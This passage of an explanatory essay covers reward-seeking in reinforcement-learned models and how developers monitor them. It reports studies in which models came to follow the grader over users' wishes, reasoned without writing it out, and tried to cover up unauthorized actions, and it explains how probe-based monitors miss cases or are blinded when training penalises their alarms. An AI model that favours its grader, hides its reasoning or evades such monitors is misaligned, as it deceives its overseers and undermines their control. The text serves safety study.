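The total amount of training is the same in every row. Variety helps the general strategy by depriving its specialised rivals of practice.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the general strategy is reward-seeking. It could equally be doing what the user intends, which also applies everywhere. The two strategies differ only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, and there reward-seeking earns more. Variety therefore helps against a habit such as running right, but it can't determine which of two general strategies an agent learns when both work in every training environment. If some graders are flawed, adding environments may even favour reward-seeking. It is then better to fix the graders, or to include cases where satisfying the grader and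 doing the task require different behaviour, and reward only doing the task.

*Physics of RL*, a post, reaches the same hypothesis with another mathematical toy model. In that model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line when starting rarity and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The calculation above has a limit that this model lacks, because with 10 units of training, a strategy that began 100,000 times less likely than its rivals could never overtake them, however many environments there were.

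The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader's. Like moving the coin, this test separates two goals that normally lead to the same behaviour.

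vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, and the two training runs may have differed in both length and variety. It does show that reinforcement learning need not have this effect. To test van der Weij and colleagues' prediction properly, researchers would have to vary the diversity of training while holding everything else fixed, then apply a test like this one.

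### Monitoring what a model is doing

If developers can't be sure which general strategy training has selected, they have to monitor the model in use. Ordinary shift detectors are of limited help. In CoinRun, a monitor might flag the coin's unusual position, but measures of the agent's skill would look normal. In Meinke's coding example, both the input and the output are ordinary. Only the model's reasons differ, and they affect its behaviour only when it concludes that no grader will catch it.

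Developers have therefore relied on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

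*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes signs that this is already happening. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

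Lindsey's team at Anthropic has responded by shifting from its long-term aim of explaining neural networks completely towards tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Many of these tools inspect the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its words. Methods that translate activations into readable text have made good progress, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

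OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and takes little compute. Layering reserves the more demanding checks for suspicious cases. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless runs and a reviewer clears 99% of those. Only 100 then need investigation. But each layer can also dismiss a real problem. If the probe and the reviewer each catch 90% of bad runs, and their mistakes are independent, only 81% of bad runs reach investigation.

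A probe is a predictive model, so distribution shift affects it too. Developers train it on misbehaviour they have already found or staged. It may learn some feature of those examples, such as an artificial setting, that is missing from the first real case. The same considerations about choosing stable features and varied environments therefore apply to the probe as well as to the model it monitors.

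The developer also has to decide whether to use the alarms in training. Penalising every run that the monitor flags in effect makes the monitor part of the reward. Suppose 10% of runs involve misbehaviour, and the monitor flags nine-tenths of these. If training eliminates everything the monitor flags and leaves the rest alone, misbehaviour falls from 10% of runs to about 1.1%, but the monitor can't detect any of what remains. A developer who keeps the monitor out of training leaves more misbehaviour in the model, but has a better chance of noticing it.
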